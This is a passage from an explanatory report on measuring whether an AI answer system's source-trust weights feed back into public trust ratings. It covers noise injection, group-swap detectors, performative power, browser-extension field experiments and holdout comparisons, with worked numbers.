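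An operator can also use the slope to correct the ratings. With a slope of 0.2, if a source's weight is ten points above average, about two points of its next rating come from that advantage. With a standard error of 0.067, the correction could range from 0.7 to 3.3 points.

Chamandy and colleagues simulated a similar correction for 100,000 items over 52 weeks. Adding more noise improved the estimates of feedback but made the published predictions worse. The best noise level they discuss had a standard deviation of 0.7, compared with 1 for the random errors in the outcomes. With a noise level of 1.3, the early predictions were poor and the later ones were not stable enough to make up for it.

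The slope may also vary with the weight. If the system never retrieved sources with weights below 40, feedback could jump at that point. Wager and colleagues' method can fit a curve with such a jump if its location is known. But the method cannot recover the curve's overall height, because the noise can be used to estimate only differences in feedback between higher and lower weights. If being cited added four points to every source's rating regardless of its weight, the method would not detect it.

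### What a slope does over many cycles

Suppose better reporting permanently adds one point to A's rating. With a slope of 0.2, the higher weight adds another 0.2 points at the next survey, those 0.2 points add 0.04 at the one after, and so on:

1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25

The loop eventually turns the one-point push into 1.25 points. A temporary push would fade to 0.2 points at the next survey and 0.04 at the one after.

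| Feedback slope | Eventual gain from a lasting one-point push | Surveys until 95% of the gain appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 points | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 points | 5 |
| 0.8 | 5 points | 14 |
| 0.95 | 20 points | 59 |

As the slope nears one, the gain becomes very large but takes many surveys to appear.

A small error in the slope also matters more as the slope nears one. With a standard error of 0.067, an estimate of 0.2 is compatible with eventual gains of 1.07 to 1.5 points, and an estimate of 0.8 with gains of 3 to about 15 points. But if the test is precise and finds no slope, a runaway loop across typical sources is unlikely, since a slope of 0.19 turns one point into only 1.23.

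A slope measured for one version of a model may not hold for the next, since each update can cause its own drift. Wager and colleagues suggest using their method for continuous monitoring, which for source trust would mean permanently keeping a little noise in the weights.

### Raising and lowering groups in turn

The checkerboard detector by Gower-Winter and colleagues changes the predictions for whole groups of cases. For loan applications, it might divide applicants by income and temporarily approve one group and reject the other, whatever the model predicts. The groups swap after a fixed number of cases (1,000 in most of the tests). If approvals attract more applications from similar people, each group should make up a larger share of applications while it is being approved.

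The analyst compares the first 100 and last 100 cases in each period, then uses a significance test to check whether cases became more common when they received the prediction that feeds the loop than when they did not.

Gower-Winter and colleagues ran the detector on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, usually 50 times for each setting.

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| No feedback | False detections in 0 to 20% of runs |
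| Longer periods between swaps | Better detection |
| Sudden intrinsic drift | A manageable loss of detection, unless the changes came more often than the swaps |
| Gradual intrinsic drift | Little effect |
| Water-quality and loan data with added feedback | Nearly perfect detection, except of the weakest feedback |
| Credit-card data with added feedback, 0.172% of cases in one class | Failure to detect it |

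The top of the false-detection range is high for a test at the 1% significance level. An operator testing sources can get a reliable threshold by reshuffling the group labels, as in the change-point test.

Intrinsic drift can still hide the effect, despite the good results for gradual drift. Gower-Winter and colleagues point out that a cluster of cases could move from one group to the other before a period ends. The detector might then mistake this movement for feedback, or the movement might cancel out real feedback.

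To apply the design to sources, the operator randomly divides the outlets into two groups. It raises one group's weights by two points and lowers the other's by two, and swaps the groups six months later. In this invented example, the slope is 0.2, all outlets gain a point in the first period and lose one in the second, and Group 1 also improves by half a point in each period for unrelated reasons.

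| | Change in Group 1's ratings | Change in Group 2's ratings | Raised group minus lowered group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period (Group 1 raised) | +1.9 | +0.6 | 1.3 |
| Second period (Group 2 raised) | −1.3 | −0.2 | 1.1 |

In the first period, one group's weights rose by two points and the other's fell by two, a difference of four. At the swap, each group moved by four points in opposite directions, a difference of eight. The estimated slope is (1.3 + 1.1)/(4 + 8) = 0.2, which is correct. The first period alone would have given an estimate of 1.3/4 = 0.33, because Group 1's own improvement would have been counted as feedback. The swap removes this error only if the improvement continues at the same pace. If the improvement stopped at the swap, the estimate would be too high.

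The operator should assign outlets to groups individually. If all the sports sites were in one group and all the political sites in the other, an election could shift trust in a whole group. More swaps also help, but each period must be long enough for people's trust to respond.

*Actions Have Consequences*, a follow-up by Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), drops the swaps and gives each case a random prediction. If 50% of people trust a source after one prediction and 52% after the other, their formula for the number of cases needed gives about 4,800 people in each group. At that size, the average result only just reaches significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes roughly twice as many people.

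They also tried the method on data from a Japanese fashion site that had placed recommended items in random positions. In the men's section, position had a tiny but significant effect on clicks across the full dataset. The method detected this effect in only 52% of random samples of 100,000. A change of one or two points in a source's weight could have an equally small effect on any single reader.

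### What outsiders can test

Researchers outside the company can't alter its source weights, but they can change what volunteers see. Hardt and colleagues define *performative power* as the largest average change that a platform could cause in its participants by any action available to it:

performative power = maximum over actions f of the average over people u of E[distance(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is the current data about a person, such as their rating of outlet A, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the platform took action f, and E is the expected value. The effect of any one action gives only a lower bound on the platform's power. The change in the average rating can also understate that power. If citations raise half of people's ratings by two points and lower the other half's by two, the average rating stays the same, but the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u) is two points.

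In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this power for search engines with a browser extension called Powermeter. Whenever a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension randomly chose whether to leave the page alone or change it, for example by swapping the top two results or hiding the ads. The change took about 40 milliseconds, too short for people to notice. A participant who repeated a search got the same version again.

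The study covered about 57,000 searches by 85 people over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42% on average. The drop was slightly larger in the detailed results, at 44%, with the result's share of clicks falling from 43% to 24%. Moving the top result down two places cut its clicks by more than half.

In every order the researchers tried, the result in first place got the most clicks. Training a search engine on those clicks could therefore reinforce whichever of these rankings it had used. But the original top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when moved there, so relevance mattered too.

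The participants were people the researchers knew or contacted personally, so they may not behave like typical users. Powermeter also measured clicks, not trust. Someone may click the first result because it is convenient, without trusting the website more. Chapekis and colleagues also found that clicks are rare with AI answers.

To measure trust, researchers would have to add a survey and keep each change in place for much longer. Powermeter used a new arrangement for each search, which assumes that one search doesn't affect behavior in the next. But trust in an outlet may build up over many answers. An extension could instead pick a random half of the outlets for each volunteer and hide their names and links for several months.

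Suppose 1,000 volunteers each rate 20 outlets before and after the test, with ten of the outlets hidden. If rating changes are independent and have a standard deviation of 20 points, the smallest detectable effect is about 0.8 points. With 85 volunteers, it would be 2.7 points. Researchers should choose outlets that the model cites often, because volunteers who would never have seen an outlet cited dilute the effect.

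A trust experiment would combine a browser extension that changes AI answers with a survey of attitudes, tools that other studies have used separately. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, report a field experiment on Google's AI answers. According to ISB's *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, more than 1,000 people used a browser extension that showed the AI summaries to some and hid them from others for two weeks. Clicks on ordinary results were about 39.8% lower where the summaries appeared. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) used an extension to reorder people's feeds on X for a week and measured their hostility toward the opposing party.

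Such an experiment would measure how citations affect trust, but not how the company's weights affect citations. The operator can find that out from its own logs.

### Why a real loop might not show up

A one-point change in a source's weight may barely affect the model's citations. A weight inside the retrieval score has some effect whenever two sources have close scores, but a preference in the model's instructions may do little, as the Icelandic test by Einarsson and colleagues suggested. AI citations also vary a lot by chance. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that Google's AI search results were less stable across repeated runs than its ordinary results and more sensitive to small edits in the question. This variation doesn't bias the slope, but it can hide a small effect on any one source. Before paying for a survey, the operator should check whether sources with raised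 weights get more citations, because the money would be wasted if they don't.

Averaging over 2,000 sources can also hide a strong loop among a few of them. If 100 famous outlets have a slope of 0.5 and the other 1,900 are cited too rarely to have a slope above zero, the average slope is 0.025, far below what the test can detect. Analyzing only the 100 outlets would raise the standard error to 3/√100 = 0.3. It would be better to use all 200,000 ratings on those outlets. Each would then get 2,000 ratings, the leftover variation would fall to about 1.2 points, and the smallest detectable slope would be 0.33.

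Trust may respond too slowly for a quarterly survey to capture the full effect. If only a quarter of the effect appears within three months, the survey will show a slope of 0.05 instead of 0.2. The operator could keep the same noise for a year, but would then have fewer independent rounds to average, and an outlet whose weight was randomly lowered would lose citations for the whole year.

Competition between sources makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose two sources compete for the same citations, so an extra point of weight for one raises its rating by 0.1 and lowers the other's by 0.1. The estimated slope then depends on how the operator changes their weights.

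| Changes to the two weights | Estimated slope |
|---|---|
| Always in opposite directions | 0.2 |
| Always in the same direction | 0 |
| Independently of each other | 0.1 on average |

Independent changes correctly measure the effect of raising one source's weight alone. But the gap between the rivals feeds back with a slope of 0.2, because one gains while the other loses. To find out whether the loop will widen the gap between close competitors, an operator should therefore also move the weights of some pairs in opposite directions.

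Finally, noise makes the answers slightly worse. With noise of one point, the system mostly swaps sources it considers almost equally suitable, so the harm to each answer should be small, though it affects everyone. Doubling the noise halves the standard error but also allows larger mistakes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues report that an experiment on Bing for the European Commission's Google Shopping case had to stop after a week because the experiment made the results worse. An operator could limit the largest change to any weight and exclude medical questions, where a slightly worse source could do more damage.

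### Compared with a holdout

Changing the weights and withholding citations answer different questions.

| | Small changes to weights | Holdout population |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How much ratings change per point of weight | The whole effect of the citations, or of the feature withheld |
| Can it explain one outlet's rise? | Rarely, because it averages over many sources | Yes, if enough people rate the outlet |
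| People who influence each other | Their influence is part of the measured effect | Spillover hides part of the effect |
| Outlets that respond to their citations | Their response is part of the measured effect | Their response largely cancels out |
| Cost | Slightly worse answers for everyone | A noticeably different product for some people |

The two results can differ without either being wrong. A holdout might show that citations added four points to A's rating while the slope is close to zero. In that case, citations helped A, but raising its weight slightly would not raise its rating further. The slope could also be 0.2 while the average holdout effect across all sources is zero, if citations help highly weighted sources and hurt their competitors.

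An operator that runs both tests can also use the noise to measure spillover. People in the holdout never see named sources, so they can't react directly to a change in a source's weight. If their ratings still follow the noise, other people or media must have passed the influence on. A slope of 0.2 in the exposed group and 0.05 in the holdout would mean that a quarter of the effect reached the holdout. But measuring such a small slope would take a large holdout. If it had 2,000 people who each rated 20 of the 2,000 sources, each source would get only 20 ratings, and the standard error of the slope would be about 0.14.
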